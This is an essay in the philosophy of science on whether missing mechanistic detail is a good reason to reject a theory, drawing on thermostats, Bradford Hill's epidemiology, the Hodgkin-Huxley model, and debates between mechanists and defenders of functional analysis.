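# Is a lack of mechanistic detail a good reason to reject a theory?

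## What a demand for mechanistic detail asks for

Some theories explain a wide range of facts with a few assumptions but describe almost none of the parts and processes that produce those facts. Critics often reject such theories for that reason, or take them less seriously. Physicians, biologists and psychologists have long argued this way, and the same complaint now appears in disputes about artificial neural networks. These networks acquire their workings in training, and their designers cannot tell from the design what those workings are.

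In the simplest version of the dispute, one person has a theory that accounts for A, B, C and D. Another asks how it works, gets no answer, and concludes that the theory should be rejected. That conclusion rests on the demand for mechanism, which says that a theory must supply a mechanism or else be rejected or downgraded. The demand covers several different tests, because people who make it want different amounts of detail and draw different conclusions when they don't get it. Some of those combinations are far more reasonable than others.

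### The thermostat

Suppose a room stays at about 20 °C all winter while the weather outside changes. That steadiness is the explanandum, the fact or capacity to be explained. An explanation answers why the explanandum holds or how it comes about. The tenant explains that a thermostat on the wall measures the room's temperature, compares it with 20 °C, and switches the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer.

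This is a functional explanation. It explains a capacity (holding the room at 20 °C) by simpler capacities (registering, comparing, switching) and their arrangement, without specifying which physical parts have them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, the philosopher Robert Cummins, who gave the most prominent modern account of such explanations, held that analysis into simpler capacities is only one stage, and that a complete explanation must also show which physical structure has them. Engineers analyse devices in much the same way. In the reference article *Thermostat*, Robbins says that any thermostat needs a sensing element, which measures changes in temperature, and a transducer, which converts the effect into control of the heating or cooling, and neither term specifies a material.

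A mechanism is more specific. On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), it consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. The tenant's thermostat might contain either of two different mechanisms. An older device has a strip made of two metals bonded back to back. Both metals shrink as the room cools, one more than the other, so the strip bends until its free end touches a contact and closes the heater's circuit. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the circuit opens. The tenant's dial sets the distance between strip and contact, which determines the temperature at which the circuit closes, so no separate part is needed to compare the room's temperature with 20 °C. In a newer device, temperature changes the resistance of a small component called a thermistor, and a chip converts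 the resistance into a number, compares it with a stored number and operates a switch. A mechanistic explanation describes whichever mechanism the tenant's thermostat actually contains. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases where different mechanisms carry out the same function. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* is pain.

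The tenant's account gives less information than a wiring diagram but much more than a record of temperatures. Hourly readings, or a curve through them, would predict tomorrow's temperature quite well without referring to what keeps it steady. They would be a phenomenal model, which describes or predicts behaviour without explaining what produces it.

The advantage of the functional explanation is its explanatory reach, the range of phenomena it explains with the same few assumptions. It explains why the heating runs longer on cold nights, why a lamp placed under the thermostat leaves the rest of the room chilly, and why turning the dial to 30 °C does not warm the room any faster (the heater is either on or off). With small changes, it also covers ovens, refrigerators and egg incubators. A description of one bimetal strip, however exact, explains far fewer phenomena.

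### How much detail the critic wants

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two readings of the question "how does it do that?" It can be a request for a history, meaning the causes that led up to the thing being explained, or for inner workings, meaning the parts whose activities make it up. An electrician's visit in 1998 belongs to the history of the steady room, and the strip belongs to its workings. On either reading, someone who asks for a mechanism is asking for at least some of the details between cause and effect. That is a loose requirement, and critics have made three demands of very different strength.

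The most modest demand is that some mechanism be possible, given what people already know. The tenant's theory meets it easily. A neighbour's theory that a framed photograph of a thermostat keeps the temperature steady does not, because nothing in a photograph both responds to temperature and acts on the heater. Failing this test is much worse than having no mechanism to propose. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill distinguished the two in *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 address on when an association shows causation. He thought it helpful if a suspected cause was biologically plausible, but "this is a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", since plausibility depends on the biological knowledge of the day. When Percivall Pott noticed an excess of scrotal cancer among chimney sweeps in the eighteenth century, there was no biology to support or refute the observation. Hill treated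 serious conflict with well-known facts about a disease separately, under its own heading.

Meeting this demand does little to support a theory, though. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, passes on two statisticians' warning that a plausible explanation is often easy to find once someone has observed an association. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, add that epidemiologists have no standard procedure for weighing such explanations, so a researcher can pick a mechanism that fits the result.

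A more serious demand is that the theory identify the mechanism at work. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver distinguishes a how-possibly model, a conjecture about parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed, from a how-actually model, which describes the parts that do produce it. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, a drawing of a bimetal strip shows how a thermostat could hold the room at 20 °C, but it doesn't describe this thermostat if the case contains a chip. Many theories offer only what Craver calls a mechanism sketch, an incomplete description in which some parts are known and placeholders, such as a box labelled "controller", fill the gaps. He regards placeholders as harmless as long as everyone remembers what they are. They mislead when a word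 such as "encode" or "process" stands for an activity nobody understands and readers take it for an explanation.

The strongest demand is for a complete description of the mechanism. For the bimetal thermostat, that would include both metals and their rates of expansion, the thickness of the strip, the small magnet that snaps the contact shut, the wiring, and anything else that affects any aspect of its behaviour. Craver doubts that more than a handful of models, if any, meet this standard, and he thinks one that did would be useless to people with ordinary memories. There is also no obvious place to stop, as Buis and van Roosmalen show with the finding that lower blood pressure prevents strokes. Lower pressure makes vessels less likely to tear, but one can then ask how that works in the cells, and then in the molecules. The questions end only at the fundamental laws of physics, which, as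 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, have no mechanism by definition. A complete description can be a goal, but if it were required, every theory in science would fail. A critic who responds to each answer by asking how that works is requiring one, perhaps without noticing.

### What follows when the detail is missing

If the theory fails to meet one of these demands, the critic may conclude that it is false, that it does not explain the phenomenon, or that it is not good enough to act on. People often confuse these conclusions, and the thermostat example shows why they shouldn't.

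The tenant has never taken the cover off and cannot say whether there is a strip or a chip inside. That is no reason to think the theory false, because it is true in both cases. Detail doesn't guarantee truth either, since a complete account of a bimetal strip would be false if the case held a chip. Whether the theory explains depends on what needs explaining. It does seem to explain why the room stays near 20 °C in a frost, although many philosophers of science would call it only the sketch of an explanation until somebody names the parts. It clearly does not explain why the device clicks, or why it stopped working last week when the rest of the flat had power. The theory is good enough for lowering the room to 18 °C, but not for repairing the device. Relying on it when throwing the device away may be dangerous, since some old thermostats contain a glass tube of mercury.

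An unmet demand for the actual mechanism supports the verdict "do not put it in the bin yet", but gives no support to "false". "False" is the right verdict in the case of the photograph on the wall, because there the critic has shown that no possible mechanism fits what we know.

Scientists sometimes draw these distinctions about their own work. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre, and the equations predicted its shape, its speed and several other features. They also wrote that this success was no evidence for the mechanism they "tentatively had in mind". Craver argues that the equations did not explain the pulse until later researchers found out how channels in the cell membrane let ions through. Philosophers dispute this, but his complaint is about explanation, and nobody involved thinks the predictions were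 wrong.

Sometimes it is reasonable to act on a theory without knowing the mechanism. Hill described about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, where ordinary death rates would have produced about one such death, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, where the expected number was less than one. Deaths from causes other than cancer were close to normal. All the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes, and nobody had identified the substance responsible. Hill wondered whether any of his listeners would hesitate to accept this as proof of a grave industrial hazard. To protect the men, an employer needed to know which jobs were killing them, but did not need to identify the substance first.

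Hill thought that the evidence needed for action depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes. He insisted that the scientific judgement about causation should ignore these consequences. A critic who calls a theory "not good enough to act on" therefore has to specify the action and the harm it could do, unlike a critic who calls the theory "false".

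Mechanisms can still bear on whether a claim is true. Hill also led the first randomised trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, which had good results. According to *Protocol*, the plan for a review of evidence on face masks, he did not take this to establish that the drug was effective, because of what researchers knew about how bacteria become resistant. In that case a known mechanism was evidence against the claim, whereas in the cases of the sweeps and the nickel workers the mechanism was unknown.

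### When the test is fair

Philosophers of science have no established doctrine about when a lack of mechanistic detail should count against a theory. Four conditions seem reasonable as working criteria: the missing detail bears on the question, rival theories face the same demand, investigators could find the detail with existing tools, and its absence is evidence of something. Arguments or cases may show that one of these criteria needs changing.

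Whether a detail matters depends on what someone wants to know. The composition of the thermostat's strip helps explain why the thermostat has drifted by two degrees in thirty years, but not why the room stays warm tonight. Hill wrote that investigators sometimes have to unravel the whole causal chain, and that sometimes "a few links may suffice". One can check whether a detail matters by imagining two different versions of it. If the answer to the original question would be the same with either version, the critic is asking about something else.

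The condition about rivals guards against the common mistake of demanding detail from one theory but not from its rival. Suppose a critic rejects the thermostat theory because it lacks a wiring diagram, but prefers the theory that the building just holds its heat well, without giving any figures for the walls. Both theories lack detail, so that lack is no reason to favour either one. Hill faced a similar objection about smoking. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and sceptics replied that some unknown feature of smokers' lives might be the real cause. Hill answered that a feature strong enough to do that would have to follow smoking so closely that it should be easy to detect. Until somebody detected it or could reasonably infer a specific one, he felt entitled to reject the suggestion. He was holding the sceptics' explanation only to the standard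 they had applied to his. Even when two theories are held to the same standard, both may have too little detail for the purpose at hand.

Whether a demand for mechanistic detail is fair depends partly on whether anyone could obtain the detail. A tenant who could unscrew a device's cover in a minute, but refuses to look while insisting on a theory about it, deserves some suspicion. Pott had no comparable way to find the mechanism. Nor, in effect, did Hodgkin and Huxley, who realised that electrical measurements alone could not single out the molecular mechanism. If nobody can yet obtain the missing detail, its absence reflects when the theory was proposed and is not a reason to call the theory false. It may still be a reason not to rely on the theory when acting. A pharmacist whose vaccine refrigerator has a sealed controller has no reason to think the maker's account of it false, but she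 may still want a second thermometer or, if the vaccine is scarce, a different refrigerator.

Missing detail is evidence against a theory when it would be less likely if the theory were true than if it were false. If somebody opens the case and finds no sensor or wires, that is strong evidence against the tenant's theory. If the cover is still on, the detail is missing only because nobody has looked. In most real cases, the search was partial or used instruments that might have missed the mechanism, so the critic has to say how good the search was.

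How much each of the four conditions matters depends on the critic's verdict. A critic who calls the theory false relies almost entirely on the last condition. A critic who says only that the theory does not explain hardly needs that condition, because both sides agree that the detail is missing and disagree about whether an explanation requires it.

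## The argument that only mechanisms explain

Much of the appeal of demanding mechanisms comes from the failure of an older theory of explanation. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers of science accepted Carl Hempel's view that explaining a fact means deriving it from laws of nature and a statement of the circumstances. Such a derivation didn't have to mention parts or processes.

Critics soon produced derivations that seemed to satisfy Hempel's conditions but explained nothing. Suppose a flagpole is ten metres tall and the sun stands 45 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be ten metres long, and this derivation seems to explain the shadow's length. But one can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, and nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. Wesley Salmon added the case of a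 man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the derivation works, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't become pregnant. An older example comes from Molière, who mocked doctors for saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. It follows that opium causes sleep, but only because the supposed law restates that fact in other words.

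Of these three examples, only the opium one suggests that an explanation should describe a mechanism. Opium does cause sleep, but the doctors didn't explain how. The flagpole and the pills show that an explanation has to cite what actually causes the outcome, which it can do without describing a mechanism.

### A test for models

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed an alternative to Hempel's theory, based on how biologists explain things. They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a final one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do, such as binding or opening. On this account, one explains opium's effect by naming the molecules in the drug, the receptors they bind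 to in the brain, and what the nerve cells then do. Later philosophers of this school, who call themselves mechanists, dropped the word "regular" so that the definition would cover mechanisms that work only once.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the idea into a test that a model must pass in order to explain. They called it the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, and Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes both of its clauses. In a successful explanatory model:

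(a) the variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon; and

(b) the possibly mathematical dependencies among these variables in the model correspond to possibly quantifiable causal relations among the mechanism's components.

A model of the bimetal thermostat might have one variable for the temperature the device registers and another for the temperature the tenant has set. The first corresponds to the position of the strip's free end, and the second to the position of the contact. The model's rule is that the heating comes on when the registered temperature falls below the set one. This rule corresponds to a causal relation, since the strip closes the circuit when it touches the contact. A curve through hourly readings of the room's temperature has no such counterparts inside the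 device.

Kaplan and Craver stated the requirement for cognitive and systems neuroscience, the fields that study mental capacities and large networks of nerve cells. They thought other philosophers had already made the case for lower-level neuroscience, so Ross points out that they in effect apply the requirement to all of neuroscience. She also quotes Kaplan's view that a model meets it if at least one variable corresponds to an identifiable part of the mechanism and at least one dependency between variables corresponds to a causal relation. Some well-known models fail even this low standard. In the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of two-handed movement, the main variable is how far one hand's rhythm lags behind the other's. The model correctly predicts that people who wag their index fingers in parallel will switch to a mirror-image pattern as they speed up. But the lag is a feature of the movement,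 not a part of whatever produces it, so Kaplan and Craver would say the model describes the switch without explaining it.

A model can pass the test and still be a poor explanation. Craver grades models on two scales. One runs from how-possibly models to how-actually models. Between them are how-plausibly models, which fit what researchers know about the parts. The other scale runs from a mechanism sketch to a complete description, and phenomenal models are at the sketch end because they leave out the whole mechanism. A model can do well on one scale and badly on the other. A computer simulation of vision may specify every step without any evidence that the brain takes those steps, whereas a rough division of a brain region into three parts may be correct but lack detail.

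In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf argues that the scale from how-possibly to how-actually measures how much evidence supports a model. He says the scale from sketch to complete description conflates how finely a model divides the system with whether it gets the system right. Leaving out irrelevant detail is usually harmless, but including parts that don't exist makes a model inaccurate. A critic who dismisses a theory as "only a sketch" should therefore say whether the theory lacks detail or is wrong about the system.

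### The nerve impulse

The mechanists' best-known case is the model that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952. The inside of a resting nerve cell is typically 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, the voltage rises rapidly to about +35 millivolts and then falls below its resting level, and for a short time afterwards the cell is harder to excite. Sodium and potassium ions (electrically charged atoms) cause these changes by crossing the cell's membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley, who worked on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, wrote the total current through the membrane as a sum of four currents:

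I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting level. The term with C is the current that charges the membrane, and the other terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. Each g is the maximum conductance for one of these currents, or how easily its ions can cross the membrane when the way is fully open. Each bracket is the difference between the voltage and the level at which those ions would have no net flow. n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 with voltage and time, and determine what fraction of the maximum conductance is available at any moment.

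Most of Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement was finding equations for n, m and h, and the powers to raise them to. With these, they could derive the threshold, height, form and speed of the impulse, the total movement of ions, and the cell's reduced response just after an impulse. They could also derive the impulses that follow a sustained injection of current, and the small oscillations below the threshold.

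The equations did not explain why the membrane lets ions through when it does. Hodgkin and Huxley thought that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the electrical behaviour equally well. For sodium, they used two variables, m and h, because this made the curves easier to fit, although they could have used one. They did have a possible mechanism in mind, in which three particles must move into place before sodium can pass and a fourth can block the way. If so, m³h is the probability that all three particles are in place and the fourth is not blocking. But this proposal depended on their choice of variables, and another choice might have suggested a different mechanism, or none. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk, whom Craver quotes, wrote more bluntly that look-up tables could have described the conductances.

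In the following decade, Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that sodium and potassium ions pass through separate water-filled pores, and that these pores are proteins with gates that open and close. Many biophysicists thought this premature. Hille recalled that at annual meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to say first that it implied nothing about mechanism. Biochemists later isolated the channel proteins and worked out their sequences, and physiologists recorded from single channels. In the textbook account that Craver gives, a change in voltage rotates a positively charged helix in the sodium channel, which opens the pore, and a ball of protein on a chain then plugs it. The very small charge that moves across the membrane when the channel opens matches what the rotating helix would carry, which Hodgkin and Huxley's equations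 gave no reason to expect.

So the later work did explain the changes in the membrane's permeability, which the equations had left unexplained. It is less clear that the impulse itself had been left unexplained. Hodgkin and Huxley already knew that changes in permeability produce the impulse and that ions flow towards a balance. Craver accepts that this knowledge was a partial explanation, a sketch, and that the equations explain a good deal once the details of the membrane and its channels are added. His complaint is about the equations on their own, but few working physiologists would use them without knowing what the terms stood for.

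### From control to parts

Nearly everyone accepts that there is such a thing as mere description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, all the main theories agree that a bird guide's account of what a species looks like, however accurate, does not explain anything of interest to biologists. They disagree about what more an explanation needs. Craver recognises that Hodgkin and Huxley's modesty can't settle this, because someone could say that they had explained the impulse and failed to notice. He therefore gives a practical argument, which in its strongest form has two premises and a conclusion:

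1. Explanations give people control over the things they explain.
2. Controlling a system requires knowledge of its parts and what they do.
3. So a model that leaves out the parts only describes the system.

Craver supports the claim about control with James Woodward's theory of causation, in which to explain something is to show how it would have been different if something else had been different. A phenomenal model can answer some questions of this kind. But since it only summarises behaviour, it doesn't show the conditions under which that behaviour would change or stop. Somebody who knows how sodium channels work can tell that tetrodotoxin, which blocks them, will prevent the impulse, and that cutting the chain should stop the ball from plugging the pore.

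Craver also uses Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. With a trap in the bottom of the tube, only three of the seven learned to push from the correct end, further from the peanut. Povinelli then turned the tube over so that the trap was on top and harmless, and the chimpanzees kept using the same rule. Craver concludes that an animal that knows only regularities is helpless after quite small changes to a system. That may be right, but a child who passes the test needs to know only that peanuts fall into holes. This is knowledge of a cause, and it doesn't require a theory of anything hidden inside the tube.

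The claim that explanations give control is too strong. Weiskopf points out that astrophysicists can explain why a disc of gas around a black hole behaves like a viscous fluid, and how fusion in stars produces neutrinos, although nobody can control either. These explanations do show what would happen if conditions were different. A mechanist can easily accept this, since Woodward's theory concerns what would follow from an ideal intervention, whether or not anyone could carry it out.

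But with this correction, the other premise has to be that answering such questions requires knowledge of the parts, which is often false. The gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without mentioning molecules, and people can use it to predict what will happen to a balloon if they warm it. They can also use Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to answer some questions of this kind. At most, then, a model without parts can be used to answer fewer questions, which makes it a shallower explanation rather than a mere description. Craver comes close to saying this at the end of his paper, where he calls phenomenal models "at best shallow explanations" and says that his argument does not rule out higher-level explanations.

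Mechanists have a better reply than insisting on control. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) say that critics have overlooked the difference between asking what led to an event and asking how something works inside. Salmon called the two kinds of answer etiological and constitutive explanation. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law helps explain why it popped, because it relates the heating to the swelling. But if somebody asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact mathematically, much like the doctors' explanation of opium. Siegel and Craver apply the mapping requirement only to constitutive explanations, and they add that a model needs only some of the mechanism's details.

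This reply narrows the claim that only mechanisms explain to the claim that only mechanisms explain how something works inside. The narrower claim is much more plausible, but less useful to a critic who wants to dismiss a theory about causes. A mechanist who makes only this claim can accept Hill's evidence that certain jobs at the nickel refinery caused cancer as an etiological explanation of the deaths. The evidence would fail only as an account of how the work produced tumours, which Hill never claimed it was.

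### Which parts, and how far down

Even when the question is about inner workings, a critic who asks for a mechanism has to know what would count as supplying it. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not said. Her example is a nerve cell that receives chemical signals at one end and then releases them at the other. In the textbook explanation, signalling molecules bind to receptors, channels open, sodium enters, and more channels open in turn along the cell until small sacs release their contents.

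She then describes three accurate but bad models of the same cell. The first replaces a cause with a side effect, a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the binding but doesn't affect what follows. The second divides the cell into four large chunks, each changing the state of the next. The third follows every atom. All three have organised parts and connect what goes into the cell with what comes out, so mechanists need some principle that excludes them.

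Woodward's theory excludes the vibration from the explanation because changing the vibration would not change the release. Franklin-Hall thinks this is a reasonable solution, but she credits Woodward for it, since his theory makes no special use of mechanisms. Machamer and others say that real causes are activities, and that activities have nothing informative in common. On that view, she says, the only reason to leave out the vibration is that competent scientists don't mention it.

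The quarter-cells are harder to exclude. Craver requires that real parts have stable properties and exist under normal conditions, and that researchers can detect them in several independent ways and use them to change other things. Quarter-cells meet all these conditions. He also counts a part as relevant if changing it can change the behaviour of the whole, and setting the whole going can change what the part does. Damage to one quarter of the cell can stop the release, and stimulating the cell changes the state of each quarter. The quarter-cells also appear to satisfy both clauses of the mapping requirement, since they are real pieces of the cell and affect one another.

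A mechanist could say that the quarter-cell model is worse because we can answer fewer questions with it. We can't use it to predict what tetrodotoxin would do, for instance. But by that measure the model that follows every atom should be the best, and most mechanists don't want to say so. Siegel and Craver largely concede this. They describe the relevance of parts and the right level of explanation as unsolved problems that mechanists and followers of Woodward will have to work on together.

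The objection weakens mechanism as a general theory of explanation more than it weakens particular requests for detail. In 1952 a physiologist could ask what lets sodium through the membrane without having a theory of what makes a good part, and people could tell when somebody had found the answer. But the bare complaint that a theory "has no mechanism" doesn't specify what kind of part is missing, and even a very bad model could satisfy it.

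Rosenberg (2018), in *Making mechanism interesting*, raises a related worry as he extends Kaplan and Craver's requirement to all the life sciences. The requirement demands difference-makers (factors that would change the explanandum if they changed) in a mechanism, in its components, in the components of those components, and so on. He suggests that this demand could eliminate many of the higher-level dependencies that biologists report, which mechanism was supposed to support. In the nerve cell, for example, "Sodium channels open when the voltage rises" relates an input to an output, just as a phenomenal model does. If that disqualifies it from explaining anything until somebody describes the helix, then the statement about the helix also explains nothing until somebody describes what underlies it.

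Some mechanists can answer with what Franklin-Hall calls the cascade view. The channels explain the impulse, the helix explains the channels, and each explanation is complete for the thing it explains, so the higher ones don't have to include the lower ones. This fits the way biologists work. Franklin-Hall objects that if adding one level of mechanism improves an explanation, mechanists need to say why adding another would not. They must also accept that the behaviour of the channels can explain the impulse before anyone knows how a channel opens. They have good reason to accept this, since otherwise nobody could explain anything about nerve cells until the physics of proteins was complete. But then the tenant can also say that the thermostat's switching explains the room's steady temperature before anyone takes the cover off.

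## The argument that functional explanations stand on their own

Perhaps a thermostat's switching can fully explain a room's steady temperature without any account of how the thermostat works inside. Many philosophers of psychology think mental capacities can likewise be explained without describing the underlying mechanisms. They usually defend the kind of explanation that Robert Cummins called functional analysis in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983).

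### The shrinking afterimage

One of Cummins's examples, which Weiskopf summarises, concerns afterimages. Someone who stares at a bright lamp and then looks at a blank wall sees a patch of colour there, and the patch seems to shrink as she walks towards the wall. Cummins explains this by simpler capacities. The person can:

1. determine whether an object is visible;
2. determine the size of its image on her retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye;
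3. determine how far away the object is; and
4. use the image's size and the distance to work out how large the object is.

The shrinking follows from how these capacities work together. An object's apparent size is roughly proportional to the size of its retinal image multiplied by its distance. When she walks towards a door, its image on her retina grows as the distance falls, so the door doesn't seem to change size. But the lamp has affected a patch of her retina that stays the same size wherever she stands, so when she halves her distance from the wall, the afterimage's apparent size should halve too. An afterimage that looks 14 centimetres wide from four metres away should look 7 centimetres wide from two.

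All four capacities belong to the person. A flow chart could show which steps use the results of which others, but none of its boxes would stand for a part of her brain. One region might carry out every step, or each step might be spread across many regions. Cummins wrote that such an analysis "seems to put no constraints at all" on how the system divides into parts. Similarly, the old thermostat has no separate part for comparing temperatures.

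When an explanation broke a capacity down into simpler ones, though, Cummins wanted evidence for the simpler capacities that was independent of the analysis. If someone explains a child's ability to divide by saying that she can copy numbers, multiply and add, there should be other signs that she can do these things.

### Pegs and money

Cummins still thought that a complete explanation would show which structures have the capacities. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor had earlier made the best-known arguments for leaving the structures out.

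In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), Putnam imagined a board with a square hole one inch high and a round hole one inch across, and a cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch high. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. One could try to derive this from the positions of all the particles and the forces between them. Or one could say that the peg and board are rigid, and that the end of the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole. Putnam preferred the second explanation, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

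1. The peg goes through one hole and not the other because of the shapes, sizes and rigidity of the peg and the board.
2. Any peg and board with the same shapes, sizes and rigidity would behave in the same way, whatever their material.
3. A good explanation cites the features that matter to the outcome and omits those that don't.
4. So the geometrical explanation is better than one that follows the particles.

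Putnam thought that explanations of the mind were like the geometrical one. His example shows that leaving out fine detail can improve an explanation, but not that explanations can do without mechanisms. The peg and the board are parts, and the edge of the hole stops the peg by pushing back on it, so a mechanist could say that Putnam had described a mechanism with two parts.

Fodor's argument, in *Special Sciences* (1974), relies on multiple realisation. The special sciences are those other than fundamental physics, such as economics and psychology. His example is Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good, because people spend the debased coins and keep the others. The law is about monetary exchanges, and people can make these with dollar bills, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque. Fodor agreed that every exchange is a physical event, but he saw no reason to think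 that physics groups these events together. He argued:

1. To reduce a special science to physics, one must match each kind of thing in its laws with a single kind in the laws of physics.
2. Things with nothing physically important in common can realise many of the kinds in the special sciences.
3. A list of such things, joined by "or", is not a kind that appears in the laws of physics.
4. So one cannot reduce those sciences to physics.

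Jaegwon Kim objected that multiple realisation is a problem for the special sciences too. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) gives Kim's example of jade, the name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Although the two are alike in some ways, they have different causal powers, so Kim thought that a discovery about one was no guide to the other. Anyone who groups things by function does run this risk, but whether a discovery about one kind holds for the other depends on the discovery. A lamp placed under either kind of thermostat will leave the rest of the room cold, because that result depends only on what the two kinds have in common.

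Fodor's argument is about reduction. Even if it succeeds, someone can accept that psychology will never reduce to physics and still think that every functional explanation leaves out something it should include.

### Functional explanations as sketches

Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011) that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, which become full mechanistic explanations once somebody fills in the missing structure. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a post announcing the paper, Piccinini called them "just elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning abbreviated ones.

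Piccinini and Craver attacked two claims, which Barberis calls Distinctness and Autonomy. Distinctness is the claim that functional and mechanistic explanations are different in kind. Autonomy is the claim that neither limits the other. Piccinini and Craver thought that explanations could be autonomous only if they were distinct, so they attacked Autonomy by attacking Distinctness. But explanations can be distinct without being autonomous. For example, a recipe and a shopping list are different kinds of text, but the recipe limits what can sensibly go on the list.

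Povich says in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* that their main reason was that functions and structures constrain each other. Suppose a psychologist explains people's actions by a store of beliefs and a store of desires. Whatever plays these roles in the brain must distinguish beliefs from desires and process them differently, and not every structure can do that. So the psychologist has already given some information about the mechanism, though not much. This is a good argument against autonomy but a weaker one against distinctness, because an explanation can give some information about a mechanism and still be a different kind of explanation from a mechanistic one.

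Their other argument was that two theories may describe different components inside a person and still predict exactly the same behaviour. A psychologist who relies only on behaviour then cannot tell which theory describes the person correctly. Piccinini and Craver concluded that a functional analysis is either an abbreviated description of a mechanism, which evidence about the parts can support, or not an explanation.

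### Weiskopf's defence

Weiskopf's reply begins by setting out the case against functional analysis in four steps:

1. Functional analyses do not divide a system into parts.
2. Explanations that do not divide a system into parts only redescribe the phenomenon or give a how-possibly model.
3. Redescriptions and how-possibly models do not explain.
4. So functional analyses do not explain.

He agrees that the argument is valid but rejects its second step. He accepts that functional analyses don't mention parts, at least when nobody adds an account of the structures that perform the functions. He mostly accepts that redescriptions and how-possibly models don't explain, although he thinks a set of how-possibly models may explain why physically different systems share a capacity.

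Mechanists say that if models don't describe parts, we can't tell how-possibly models, which describe how a system could work, from how-actually models, which describe how it does work. Since Weiskopf thinks this distinction is a matter of evidence, he answers that researchers can collect evidence about capacities as well as parts. For example, they may propose one breakdown of a capacity and then find that people exercise it in a different way.

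Functional analyses can also be more or less accurate. Suppose a psychologist says that people can rotate an image in their minds. She might add that they do it in steps of two degrees, or of five, or that they rotate the image before they shift it sideways. Each addition makes the analysis more detailed and could be wrong, even though none of them refers to a part of the brain.

Saul Sternberg's memory experiment (1969) is a good test of this defence. Lawrence Shapiro used it against Piccinini and Craver, and Rumana discusses it at length. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. They pulled one of two levers to say whether it had been on the list. Someone who checked a list of six in order and stopped at a match would compare 3.5 numbers on average when the test number was on the list and all six when it wasn't, so she should answer faster when there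 is a match. Sternberg found that people took equally long in both cases, and inferred that they went through the whole list every time.

This was evidence about the mental steps people take, obtained without examining their brains, and it counted against the plausible idea that they stop searching when they find a match. But it didn't establish Sternberg's account. James Townsend later showed that a search that checks all the items at once, but slows down as the list grows, can produce the same pattern of times. So Weiskopf seems right that behaviour can support or undermine a functional explanation. Piccinini and Craver were right that behaviour may fit more than one explanation, but evidence about the brain can too. When that happens, it is a reason to get more evidence of whatever kind would distinguish between the explanations.

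### A model of object recognition

Weiskopf makes his case without relying on Cummins's analyses. He thinks many models in psychology divide the mind into components and describe causes, but aren't mechanistic, because the components needn't correspond to parts of the brain. One example is JIM ("John and Irv's Model"), which John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992 to explain how people recognise an object from different viewpoints.

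JIM processes a line drawing in seven layers. The first represents the drawing's edges. The second represents corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions, and the third uses these to represent attributes such as size, orientation and whether a side is straight or curved. Together, these attributes identify simple solid shapes called geons, such as blocks, cylinders and cones. The fourth and fifth layers represent how the geons are related, such as whether one is above or beside another. The sixth combines each geon with its relations, and the seventh classifies the object. A mug, for example, might be represented as a cylinder with a curved tube beside it.

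The JIM model has some experimental support. Enlarging a picture of an object, moving it to one side or mirror-reversing it has little effect on how well people or JIM recognise the object. Both do worse when the picture is rotated in its own plane.

Weiskopf argues that this success does not depend on finding seven matching layers in the brain. There may be no separate areas for corners, axes and filled regions. As long as some stable pattern of activity represents the right information and has the right effects at each stage, the model is correct about how people recognise objects.

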